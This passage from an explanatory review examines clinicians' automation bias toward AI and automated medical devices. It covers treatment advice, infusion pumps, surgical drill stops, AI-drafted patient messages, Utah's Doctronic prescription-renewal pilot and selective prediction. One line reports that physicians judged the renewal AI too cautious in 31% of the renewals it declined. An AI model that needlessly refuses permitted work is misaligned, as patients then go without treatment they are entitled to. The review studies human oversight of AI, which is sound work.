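Counting over-reliance requires first choosing a standard for the right treatment, and changing the standard can change whether a decision counts as an error. A clinician who followed the AI's advice and gave the 63-year-old woman fluid made a commission error if her own clinician was right, but no error if the attending physicians were right. A clinician who rejected the AI's advice and gave the 76-year-old woman fluid relied too little on the AI if its advice was best, but was right to reject it by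 the standard of either her own clinician or the attending physicians.

Agreement with the attending physicians' majority was 63% without AI and 50% with it, but this drop is weak evidence that the AI led clinicians astray. The researchers derived the majority from some of the same unaided decisions that they then compared with it, so the 63% is partly circular. Only about four attending physicians judged each patient without AI. Of the 36 decisions with AI that departed from the majority, only six fully matched the AI's advice. The AI may have unsettled clinicians without persuading them, or they may have disagreed with one another.

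Researchers can avoid the problem by using cases on which experts agree. Mastrianni and colleagues had two physicians review each potential case and dropped four because the physicians disagreed about whether the child needed blood. This gave the study a clearer standard but also removed some of the cases in which a doctor might most want advice.

Wrong treatment advice can do harm when such a standard exists. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which wrong AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate than they were unaided. The general practitioners in Goddard's experiment also replaced some correct prescriptions with wrong ones after seeing advice.

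### Caution over switching antibiotics

*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) reports a more reassuring result. Forty-two clinicians from 23 British hospitals read 12 cases of patients on intravenous antibiotics and decided whether each could switch to oral ones. The researchers assigned them to see either the usual information or the same information with an AI recommendation. Many decisions were similar with and without the AI, and the researchers report that clinicians could identify and ignore incorrect advice. The clinicians opened the AI's explanations only 9% of the time, so they seem to have judged most recommendations against their own view of the case.

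*How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, published by CAMO-Net, the research network behind the study, presents this as a challenge to concerns about automation bias. The study was too small to settle the matter. About 21 clinicians judged each case with the AI and about 21 without it. If half of each group chose to switch, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 30 percentage points, so wrong advice on a particular case could have misled one clinician in five without producing a significant result.

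Where the researchers found a significant difference in decisions, the AI had made clinicians less likely to switch patients off intravenous antibiotics (odds ratio 0.13, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50). CAMO-Net links this to the culture of caution that clinicians described in interviews.

Caution can look like scepticism about AI. A doctor who habitually keeps patients on intravenous drugs will reject a wrong recommendation to switch without noticing the error, and will just as readily accept a wrong recommendation to wait, which can prolong intravenous treatment unnecessarily. To distinguish caution from good judgement, researchers would have to report results separately for wrong advice to switch and wrong advice to wait, each with its own unaided baseline.

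### One alternative or several

Software that selects treatments can offer one option or a short list. A short list counts as less automation on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it seems to leave the doctor more to decide.

*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) tested how the number of suggested alternatives affected the decisions of 402 American primary care physicians. Each physician read two written cases. In one, the existing plan was to refer a patient with hip pain to a surgeon. In the other, a patient with back pain had asked for more oxycodone, an opioid. The alternatives were all anti-inflammatory painkillers with similar risks and benefits, which the hip patient would take in addition to being referred. Half of the physicians saw one alternative in each case, and the others saw at least two.

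| Case | Chose an alternative when offered one | Chose an alternative when offered two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Both | 44.0% | 62.1% |

The adjusted odds ratio was 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30). Physicians choosing at random would also pick an alternative more often from a longer list, but the proportion would keep rising as the list grew. In the back pain case, 55% of physicians picked an alternative when the list had two, 59% when it had three and 55% when it had four.

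The result reverses a well-known 1995 experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which offering family physicians two medicines instead of one reduced the share who prescribed either by 19 percentage points. (The original abstract, which one of Altinger's co-authors quotes in Collins (2025), *More options, more action*, gives the shares as 72% and 53%, while Altinger and colleagues give 47% and 28%. Subtracting either pair from 100 produces the other, so one pair probably counts the physicians who did not prescribe.)

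All the options in Altinger's trial were reasonable, including the existing plan, so choosing an alternative was not an error and the trial did not measure automation bias. It does show that a lower level of automation can influence doctors' choices more than a higher one. One possible reason is that every drug on the list was of the same class. A doctor who sees three anti-inflammatories beside one opioid may take the list as strong advice to avoid the opioid.

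A list of drugs from a single class could be dangerous if the whole class were wrong for the patient. Anti-inflammatories can damage the kidneys, so a doctor treating someone with advanced kidney disease would gain nothing from comparing four of them. In the military command experiment described earlier, accuracy fell most when a faulty aid picked out a single best option. A list may protect people from that kind of error only if it includes a suitable treatment and gives them a reason to compare it with the others.

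### How well the boundary holds for clinicians

Of the clinical studies described here, only Adam and colleagues' experiment compared faulty assessments, shown as flags, with faulty recommendations. It supports the claim that clinicians follow a faulty recommendation more readily than a faulty flag, at least in that task and with that wording. The trauma study tested wrong recommendations but not wrong assessments, and the sepsis and antibiotic studies had no group that received an assessment alone.

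Comparing results across studies cannot fill the gap. The experts in the trauma study rarely gave up a right answer, while many of the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment gave the wrong category after a wrong suggestion. This does not mean that treatment recommendations are safer than diagnostic readings, because the radiologists saw the suggestion from the start, while most of the trauma experts had answered before seeing it. The Nigerian health workers were better at rejecting bad advice about prescriptions than about tests, but both kinds of advice were recommendations, so the result does not compare recommendations with assessments.

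The boundary probably matters less when the diagnosis determines the treatment. If everyone with a certain diagnosis receives the same drug, a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis will order the wrong drug whether or not the software recommends it. A recommendation can do additional harm when choosing a treatment unaided would have led the doctor to recheck the evidence. For example, a doctor considering a transfusion for the bleeding patient might have checked the patient's haemoglobin.

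An experiment on that case would need three groups of doctors: one with no software, one shown the wrong sepsis score, and one shown the same score with the treatment it implies. The researchers would record the diagnosis, the treatment and whether each doctor checked the haemoglobin. If each doctor judged one case, the experiment would need about 390 doctors in each of the last two groups to have 80% power to detect a fall in correct treatment from 55% with the score alone to 45% with the recommendation added. In the trauma study, participants saw a wrong recommendation in only 71 decisions.

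## Devices and software that act: automated action

If software recommends norepinephrine for a patient who is bleeding into his abdomen, a doctor has to order the drug before it can harm him. A self-adjusting pump raises the dose without waiting for an order when his blood pressure falls, and keeps raising it until someone intervenes. A nurse who would never have chosen the drug can leave it running because they are busy with another patient.

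When a machine acts, the clinician's job is to supervise it, and the typical mistake is an omission error, in which the clinician fails to notice that the machine is doing the wrong thing. For example, to stop an automated pump, a nurse has to notice the rising dose, realise that something other than sepsis might explain it, and take over by hand, all while the patient is still receiving the treatment. Some errors are complete before anyone can notice them, as when a surgical drill cuts a nerve.

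*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites general research on automation in which people supervising even an unreliable system caught fewer failures than people doing the task by hand.

There is very little experimental evidence on clinicians. The studies of surgery and anaesthesia described here measured how well people or patients did while the device worked properly. None tested whether clinicians would notice and take over when a device was deliberately made to do something harmful, so they can't show how common automation bias is at this stage.

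### Approval, veto and acting alone

*Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* distinguishes automation from tools and machines. A tool is powered by its user, and a machine has outside power but stays under the user's direct control. Automation adjusts its own operation, without further instruction, to reach a goal the user has set. By these definitions, a hand-pushed syringe is a tool, a pump running at a fixed rate is a machine, and a pump that adjusts its own rate is automation.

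An automated system may need a clinician's approval before acting (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), act unless a clinician vetoes it (level 6), or act alone (level 7 and above). If it acts alone, the clinician can only stop or reverse an action it has already started.

Suppose a program prepares 1,000 prescriptions, 50 of them wrong. A doctor has time to read 600 properly and catches 24 of the 30 wrong ones among them. The other 20 wrong prescriptions are among the remaining 400.

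| Arrangement | What happens to the 400 unread prescriptions | Wrong prescriptions sent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, and the doctor leaves them waiting | Delayed | 6 |
| Approval, and the doctor approves them unread | Sent | 26 |
| Veto | Sent | 26 |
| Acting alone | Sent | 50 |

If the software acts alone, the doctor can still correct 24 of the 50 errors afterwards, but some patients may already have taken the drug. Requiring approval is safer than allowing a veto only if the doctor leaves unread prescriptions waiting, which would also delay 380 sound ones. If the doctor approves everything in the queue at the end of the day, patients are no better protected than they would be with a veto.

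People may also check more carefully when they have a fixed period for a veto, as they did in Lorenz's life-support experiment.

### Navigation that informs surgeons

In image-guided surgery, a camera tracks the surgeon's instrument, and a screen shows its position on a scan taken before the operation. The team must first calibrate the system by lining up the patient with the scan. If the alignment later slips by a few millimetres, the screen shows the instrument in the wrong place. In its basic form, the system only displays information, and the surgeon makes all the decisions and cuts.

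Manzey and colleagues surveyed 213 surgeons at 94 German hospitals who used such systems. Most said they tested the system repeatedly during long operations, and 97% said they tested it before critical steps. But 42 (about 20%) said they made no further checks after the initial calibration, and seven said they would not check even before a critical step. Fifteen (7%) said they would follow the system if it contradicted their own judgement.

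Surgeons may sometimes be right to follow the system when it conflicts with their own judgment, because a well-calibrated system may locate an instrument in a bleeding cavity more accurately than a surgeon can through an endoscope. The 42 surgeons who never rechecked calibration are a clearer sign of complacency, since calibration can fail during an operation. However, the survey data are surgeons' descriptions of their own habits and include no observed operations or error counts.

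The surgeons felt that navigation improved their situation awareness. They did not think it was eroding their own skills, but they expected it to hold back novices.

### A drill that stops itself

In 2011, the same research group published results from testing a more automated system. It tracks the surgeon's drill continuously and stops it at the edge of a safe area marked on the scan beforehand. The surgeon still does the drilling, but the system determines where the drill must stop and stops it without waiting for the surgeon's approval.

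The researchers recruited 14 advanced medical students and newly qualified doctors who had never performed the operation. It involves removing infected bone behind the ear without damaging the facial nerve, a large vein called the sigmoid sinus, or other delicate structures nearby. After two practice sessions without the automatic stop, each participant operated on an artificial skull once by hand and once with the stop, in varying order.

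| Measure | By hand | With the automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Average time | 64 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Workload rating (0 to 20) | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Correct answers about the anatomy (out of 3) | 1.64 | 1.0 |

All three injuries were to the sigmoid sinus and would have been serious in a real patient. With so few injuries, chance could explain why they all happened in the unaided operations, since that would occur one time in eight even if the device made no difference. But a senior surgeon who did not know which method the participants had used also rated complications as less likely after the operations with the device.

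Much of the extra time and workload seems to have come from false stops, such as when the camera lost sight of the drill. Participants then had to look up from the microscope to find out why the drill had stopped. Their frustration rating was 15.0 with the device and 6.4 without it. They were also slower to press a pedal when they heard a tone, which suggests they had less attention to spare. Yet their heart rates rose less during the operation, perhaps because they were less afraid of hitting something.

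The drop in anatomical knowledge fits the idea that people know less about a situation when a machine does more of the work, but the evidence is weak. Anatomical knowledge was the only one of four measures of situation awareness to fall significantly, and only on a one-tailed test. The drop would not have met the usual cut-off for significance on a two-tailed test. Participants judged the drill's distance from the surrounding structures about equally well with and without the device.

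Most importantly, the protection never failed, so a participant who had stopped watching for the sigmoid sinus and simply drilled until the device cut out would have had a perfect safety record. The same habit could be disastrous if someone had marked the safe area wrongly or the calibration had slipped. The experiment therefore shows that a working device may prevent injuries, but it can't show automation bias. Detecting that would require some operations in which the drill failed to stop, on the same artificial skulls that other participants operated on by hand.

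In a second experiment, 21 medical students practised the operation in five sessions, 11 with the device and ten without. All then operated by hand, and nobody injured a protected structure. Both groups had become faster and more aware of the anatomy. The experiment found no measurable harm to skill, although the surgeons in the German survey had expected navigation to hold back novices.

The study was too small to rule out such harm. Even if students trained with the device had a true injury rate of 20%, all 11 would avoid injury about 9% of the time. The senior surgeon gave higher ratings to the finished work of students who trained by hand, but this comparison combined the operations before and after training, so part of the difference may have existed before training. The students could also see the bone directly and compare it with the display. Trainees doing keyhole surgery have a poorer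 view and might come to depend more on the device.

The group later had seven experienced surgeons perform the simulated operation with and without the automatic stop. The pattern was similar. The device improved the quality of the result and reduced physical signs of effort, but the surgeons took longer and reported a higher workload.

Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2017), in *Impact of image-guided surgery on surgeons' performance*, reviewed research on navigation systems that only inform the surgeon and on those that intervene, and found that both seem to make surgery safer. Systems that only inform also seem to shorten operations and reduce the workload surgeons report, while systems that intervene can lengthen operations and increase workload. The intervening systems do more, but they gave surgeons another thing to manage, although a device with fewer false stops might not.

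### Pumps and automated anaesthesia

Karsh (2009), in *Clinical Practice Improvement and Redesign*, counts "smart" infusion pumps among the devices that automate treatment. Most smart pumps check the dose a nurse enters against stored limits for that drug, then deliver it. A nurse who means to enter 4 but types 6 will get no warning if 6 is within the limits. If the nurse takes the lack of a warning as confirmation, the result is an omission error much like those with prescribing alerts, except that the pump then delivers the wrong dose.

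Staff can also rely too little on devices at this stage. Karsh notes that bar-code systems, which check a drug before a nurse gives it, have led to many workarounds, including not scanning the drug at all.

A closed-loop system, such as the self-adjusting norepinephrine pump, also chooses the dose. In anaesthesia, it might base the dose on the patient's brain activity. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* reports that an automated system was no worse than anaesthetists, within the margin set for the trial, at keeping sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation on target. All three were on target 87% of the time, compared with 73% in an earlier study, although the studies are not directly comparable.

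Time on target measures how well the device controls the patient, not how well the anaesthetist supervises the device. An anaesthetist who never looked at the screen would have the same score as one who checked it every minute, as long as nothing went wrong.

A device can also do its own task correctly while the patient has a different problem. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* describes a randomised trial of a system that automatically gave patients the painkiller remifentanil during burn surgery. Patients' depth of anaesthesia, which depends largely on a different drug, propofol, was on target only 37% of the time with the system and 43% with standard practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups, patients were too deeply anaesthetised for at least half of the time. An anaesthetist who assumed that the system was controlling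 the whole anaesthetic could miss this problem.

Checking a closed-loop system is hard because the same sensor often controls the treatment and supplies the number on the screen. Suppose an automated insulin pump is treating a hospital patient whose glucose is a normal 5 mmol/L, but the sensor under the skin reads 12. The pump gives more insulin. A nurse who looks at the screen sees high glucose and a pump responding appropriately. Only a blood test would show that the extra insulin is dangerous. A ventilator that adjusts a patient's oxygen according to a fingertip probe has the same weakness.

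Clinicians also have to know whether the machine is in control. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* notes that companies began promoting automated anaesthesia systems in Japan in 2023, and that developers have largely overlooked the need for anaesthetists to switch between modes by hand. An anaesthetist who forgets to turn the automatic mode back on may wait for an adjustment that the system will not make, a form of over-reliance that can occur even when the system is working properly.

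One argument for automating routine work is that it frees clinicians to watch the patient. Tse, Li and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*. They randomly assigned 20 anaesthetists in Hong Kong to a simulated operation in which either they or a computer recorded the patient's vital signs. Those with the computer reported a lower workload (34.2 compared with 46.7), but both groups scored 56.7% on detecting the events used to test their vigilance. With only 20 anaesthetists, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

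### Messages that a doctor approves

Software that drafts replies to patients' messages sends a reply only after a clinician approves it. But the patient may then follow the advice that evening, and the clinician may hear nothing more about it.

In Biro and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, the 20 physicians failed to fix two-thirds of the four faulty drafts on average, and only one fixed all four, according to PcMED Project. Yet 90% of them considered the drafts trustworthy.

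These physicians were shown every draft, but clinicians in practice can ignore them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used AI drafts only 19.4% of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low uptake in live pilots, and clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they used. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations in which drafts often lacked clinical context, so correcting them could add to a doctor's work.

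Low use of the drafts limits the harm. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error and clinicians miss two-thirds of those errors. About 33 of 1,000 replies would go out with a serious error if clinicians used a draft for every reply, but only six or seven would if they used 194 drafts. Clinicians probably also choose the better drafts, which would reduce the number further.

Improving the drafts could therefore increase the number of errors that reach patients. If the error rate fell by half but clinicians began using drafts for 800 of every 1,000 replies, about 13 faulty messages would go out, twice as many as before. Whether patients would be worse off depends on how many mistakes clinicians make when they write replies themselves.

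### Automated prescription renewals in Utah

A pilot in Utah is designed to move from software that needs human approval to software that acts alone. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask a chatbot made by Doctronic to renew a prescription. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then send a renewal to a pharmacy or pass the request to a doctor, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot covers 191 common drugs and excludes injections and controlled substances. The chatbot cannot start or change a treatment.

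Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals has three planned phases. In the first, a physician reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy. In the second, physicians review every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients, according to Healthesystems and Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says Doctronic will check 10% of cases. In the third, Doctronic will check only a random sample. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase.

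Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

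The 97% approval rate favors the AI because only the cases that the first physician questioned went to a second physician, whose review could raise the rate but not lower it. If the second had also reviewed the renewals that the first approved, and had questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only 83% of cases.

Even the 91% agreement rate does not show how well the physicians were checking. Suppose 40 of 1,000 recommended renewals are unsafe. Physicians would agree with the AI 91% of the time if they caught all 40 and questioned 50 safe ones, but also if they caught only 10 and questioned 80 safe ones. The state could tell these cases apart by slipping known errors into the queue, or by having physicians decide on some requests before they see the AI's recommendation.

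The difference matters because the physicians' check is temporary. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report each month how often physicians agree with the AI. Physicians who approve renewals too readily would raise that rate. If officials then treated a high rate as a reason to move to the next phase, automation bias in the first phase would help to justify removing the check.

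The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent review. They also judged the renewals on information the AI had gathered. If a patient taking a drug that can raise potassium doesn't mention a worrying blood test result, the physician may have no way to find out. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record, which would give reviewers a source of evidence other than the chatbot.

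The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It warned that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment could stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that the pilot included many safeguards and promised to involve the board more in future. A busy doctor can also renew a prescription without reassessing the patient, so a fair test of the chatbot would compare it with ordinary renewals for similar patients.

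About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a clinician had to authorise every request, so this record is weak evidence of what will happen when the software acts alone. It also covers few patients. Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2%.

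Utah is expanding its experiment with AI in medicine. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed pilots involving the companies Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

Once Doctronic's software acts alone, reviewers will be able to catch its errors only after the fact. A patient with a 90-day renewal could take an unsuitable drug for weeks before a monthly review, and most cases might never be reviewed. If ten of 1,000 renewals were unsafe, a random check of 10% would miss all ten about a third of the time.

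## What clinicians can check, and what helps them check

A physician who reviews one of Doctronic's renewals may have little to check it against, because the chatbot collected much of the information. A radiologist who sees a tool's mark on a mammogram has the whole image on the same screen. These tools automate different stages of the work, but the difference in how hard they are to check could matter more. If so, clinicians over-rely on a tool when checking it takes too much effort, or when all their evidence comes from the tool.

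### What a check costs

| Output | Evidence to check it against | What makes checking hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on a scan | The image | Judging a mark takes seconds, but finding an unmarked cancer means searching the whole image |
| Summary of a record | The full record, or the patient | Reading the record uses up the time the summary saved |
| Risk score | The measurements behind it and the patient's condition | No single finding shows whether a risk of 72% is right |
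| Treatment recommendation | Guidelines, a drug reference and the patient's chart | A dose is easy to look up, but experts may disagree about the best treatment |
| Finished action | An examination, a blood test or a separate sensor | The check may come too late to prevent harm |

With most of these tools, it is easier to check what the tool produced than to find what it left out. A doctor can catch an invented allergy in a summary by looking it up, which takes less than a minute, but would have to read the whole record to be sure no allergy is missing.

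A summary is easier to check when the patient is in the room. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot used before specialist consultations. A classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. The researchers took this as evidence that physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if physicians had copied assessments that matched their own, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle a wrong assessment.

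Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how long it takes and how often the tool is wrong. Suppose 5% of summaries contain a serious error, a careful check catches 80% of these errors, and staff need two hours to correct each one that is missed. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 120 = 4.8 minutes, so it is worth doing if it takes two minutes but not if it takes ten. If the software improves until only 1% of summaries contain a serious error, a check saves about one minute on average, and even a two-minute check takes longer than it saves. Harm to patients is harder to convert into minutes, but the calculation shows why clinicians might reasonably check a good tool less, and why making checks quicker could achieve more than telling clinicians to be careful.

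### Where the two explanations disagree

Suppose one program gives a patient a wrong sepsis score and another recommends a wrong antibiotic dose. The score comes from an earlier stage of automation, so the lumberjack effect implies the wrong dose should mislead more doctors. If the difficulty of checking matters most, the wrong score should mislead more, because a doctor can look up a dose in half a minute but has no reference that lists the right score.

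The explanations also predict different results from redesigning a single tool. Displaying the bleeding patient's haemoglobin next to his sepsis score would leave the stage of automation unchanged, so it should reduce errors only if the effort of finding the haemoglobin contributed to them.

The evidence for the checking explanation is mixed. In Manzey's life-support experiment, all three aids gave the same diagnosis, and students had the same means of checking it. They accepted the wrong diagnosis about equally often whatever the aid did next, which fits the checking explanation. But that explanation can't easily account for the crisis hotline experiment, where clinicians followed biased recommendations more than biased flags even though every group had the same call summary to check against.

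Both explanations could be partly right, because a recommendation may remove the reason to look for more evidence. To measure each effect, researchers could show doctors a wrong sepsis score with or without a recommended treatment, and put the haemoglobin result either beside the score or several clicks away. If moving the result changed the error rate by 20 percentage points and adding the treatment changed it by five, hospitals would do better to redesign the screen than to remove the recommendation.

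### How much prescribers checked

According to the 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, users defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to corroborate. A reanalysis of Lyell's prescribing experiment with 120 medical students complicates that claim. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used computer logs to see which drug reference entries the students opened and for how long. They excluded cases in which they had interrupted the students.

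Checking was about as easy as it could be. The reference was built into the prescribing system, the students had no time limit, and the researchers had told them to believe the reference if it contradicted an alert. Even so, 11 students never opened it. In cases where students opened it, they spent 34% of their time reading it when the software was switched off, 27% when its alerts were wrong and 18% when its alerts were right.

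The alerts also affected which entries students read. Students opened the dangerous medicine's entry about as often when the software correctly warned about it as when the software was off. They opened that entry less often when the software was on but failed to warn about the medicine.

Students who did not open the relevant entry generally made more errors, with two exceptions. In the simpler cases without alerts, the difference was not statistically significant. When the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine, opening its entry made no difference to how often students prescribed it, presumably because they already knew of the danger from the alert. When the alerts were wrong, students who wrongly left out a safe medicine had spent 24% of their time on the reference, compared with 30% for those who prescribed it.

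Lyell and colleagues think reduced checking very likely caused errors, but they did not randomly assign students to check more or less. A student who already suspected a medicine would have been more likely both to open its entry and to reject the medicine.

Many students opened the right entry and still made the error. Among those who opened the entry for the dangerous medicine, 35% prescribed it when the software was off, and 46% did so when the software had failed to warn them. Of the students who opened the entry for a wrongly flagged medicine, 46% still left it out. This resembles the "looking-but-not-seeing" in Manzey's experiments.

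These figures suggest a limit to what compulsory checking could achieve. Suppose the system made every student open the right entry, and 46% still missed the danger. Omission errors with wrong alerts would fall from about 78% to 46%, close to the 49% rate with no software. That is probably optimistic, because students who have to open an entry may read it less carefully than those who choose to. (The 78% and 49% also include the interrupted cases.)

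The experiment also varied how much there was to check, with three medicines in simple cases and eight in complex ones. When students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time on it in simple cases and 20% in complex ones. Multiplying these shares by the median time per case gives roughly a minute of reading in both, although the complex cases had five more medicines to look up.

The complex cases did not produce more automation bias than the simple ones, as they should have if the effort of checking drives the bias. Students were also no less likely to open the entry that mattered in the complex cases. Lyell and colleagues suggest that even the simple cases may have been complex enough to produce the bias. Another possibility is that students decided whether to check by looking for alerts, with little thought to how long checking would take.

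### When the AI declines to answer

If clinicians often miss errors even when they check for them, it may be safer to hide doubtful output, an approach called selective prediction. Developers have usually estimated its benefits by assuming that clinicians who receive no prediction will perform as they would without AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians reviewed written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could need any combination of the three.

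Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, they replaced the scores that were likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you" and left the rest visible. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message did not mean the condition was absent.

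The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's scores were nearly always wrong:

| Measure | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing the wrong scores lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them recovered five of those points. The remaining gap of seven points was not statistically significant. (The researchers estimated each row with a separate statistical model, so the rows don't match exactly. Error rates of 41% and 42% would normally mean an accuracy of 58% or 59%, which would be a larger recovery.)

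Withholding the scores almost eliminated the extra unneeded treatment but did not reduce undertreatment, which remained significantly above the unaided rate. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients. They suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the condition was absent, despite the instructions. Another possibility is that the visible scores made other conditions come to mind more easily. If the AI shows a high score for heart failure and withholds the one for pneumonia, a doctor may treat only the heart failure.

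The order of the cases may also have contributed, because the unaided cases always came first. If clinicians became less inclined to treat as the survey went on, they would have left more patients undertreated. But they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments, and the rate of unneeded treatment did not fall below its unaided level.

Previous experience with decision support seemed to help. When the wrong scores were withheld, the 78 clinicians who had used such tools in practice returned to their unaided accuracy of 61%. The other 181 reached 55%, compared with 64% unaided. These comparisons were exploratory, and the experienced users were also more likely to be physicians, older and male.

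The experiment tested a better filter than a hospital could buy, because the researchers used the patients' confirmed diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. Only about 11% of the hidden scores were correct. A real program would have to estimate which scores were wrong without those diagnoses, so it would show some misleading scores and hide more of the useful ones.

### A warning light beside ChatGPT's advice

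Software can also show doubtful advice with a warning. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They asked 72 physicians to assess six written cases, for which they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating shown was the average of ratings from three LLMs from different families. Physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

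If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, it amounted to about 15 points in each. But some of it may have come from the sound cases, if favourable ratings encouraged physicians to accept good advice. The trial had no unaided group, so it is unclear whether physicians with the warnings did better or worse on the flawed cases than they would have alone. And because one group received both the benchmark figure and the case-by-case ratings, the trial cannot show which helped.

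A traffic light is also a machine's output, and a physician can over-rely on it. If the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician sees a green light beside wrong advice. The trial probably understates that risk because researchers planted the errors. Other models are unlikely to repeat a planted error, but they may make the same errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, since companies train these models on much of the same text. A test with ChatGPT's own errors would show how much protection the lights give in practice.

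### Explanations, training and deciding first

An explanation helps a clinician check a tool only if it shows something the clinician can compare with other evidence. The heat maps in Jabbour's earlier experiment showed that the biased models were relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but they did not clearly reduce the harm those models caused.

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) studied explanations for a tool that advises whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Twenty-three clinicians judged five invented cases with the tool's score and recommendation, then five more with an explanation of which measurements had influenced the score as well. The explanations did not significantly change clinicians' trust in the tool or their understanding of it.

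The researchers designed one case in each set so that the tool would wrongly recommend sending the patient home. The tool considers only the severity of COVID-19, and these patients needed admission because of complications of their cancer treatment. A clinician could discover the mistake by reading the case notes. Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced automation bias but also made some participants more likely to favour information that confirmed their existing view. Both findings are tentative because each set had only one faulty recommendation and the patients differed between sets. Almost all the clinicians (22 of 23) wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was, which might help them decide when to check.

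Training has not prevented automation bias either. In Qazi's first trial, planted errors lowered the scores of physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The trial of warning lights required at least ten hours of training, according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. The lights still improved scores. Neither trial had an untrained group, so training may have helped somewhat. Letting clinicians see a tool fail may work better than telling them it can. Students in Manzey's second experiment who had seen one wrong diagnosis were much less likely to accept another, though the experiment did not test how long that caution lasted.

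Another proposal is for clinicians to record their own answer before they see the tool's, which guarantees that they examine the evidence at least once. In the trauma study, participants who had already chosen correctly rarely gave up their answer for a wrong recommendation, whereas those who had not yet answered followed the wrong advice half the time. But nobody assigned participants to decide early or late, so the undecided ones may have been facing harder cases.

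Deciding first can also make clinicians less likely to correct their mistakes. Participants in the trauma study who had already chosen wrongly seldom corrected their answer when the recommendation was right. If clinicians give up fewer right answers but also correct fewer wrong ones, the overall effect depends on how often they are right before they see the recommendation. Deciding first also saves no time, so a hospital that bought software to speed up its work would lose much of the benefit. It makes more sense for a diagnosis that a doctor would consider anyway than for a summary of a long record, because the doctor would have to read the whole record before seeing the summary.

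### Clinicians' checks as a legal safeguard

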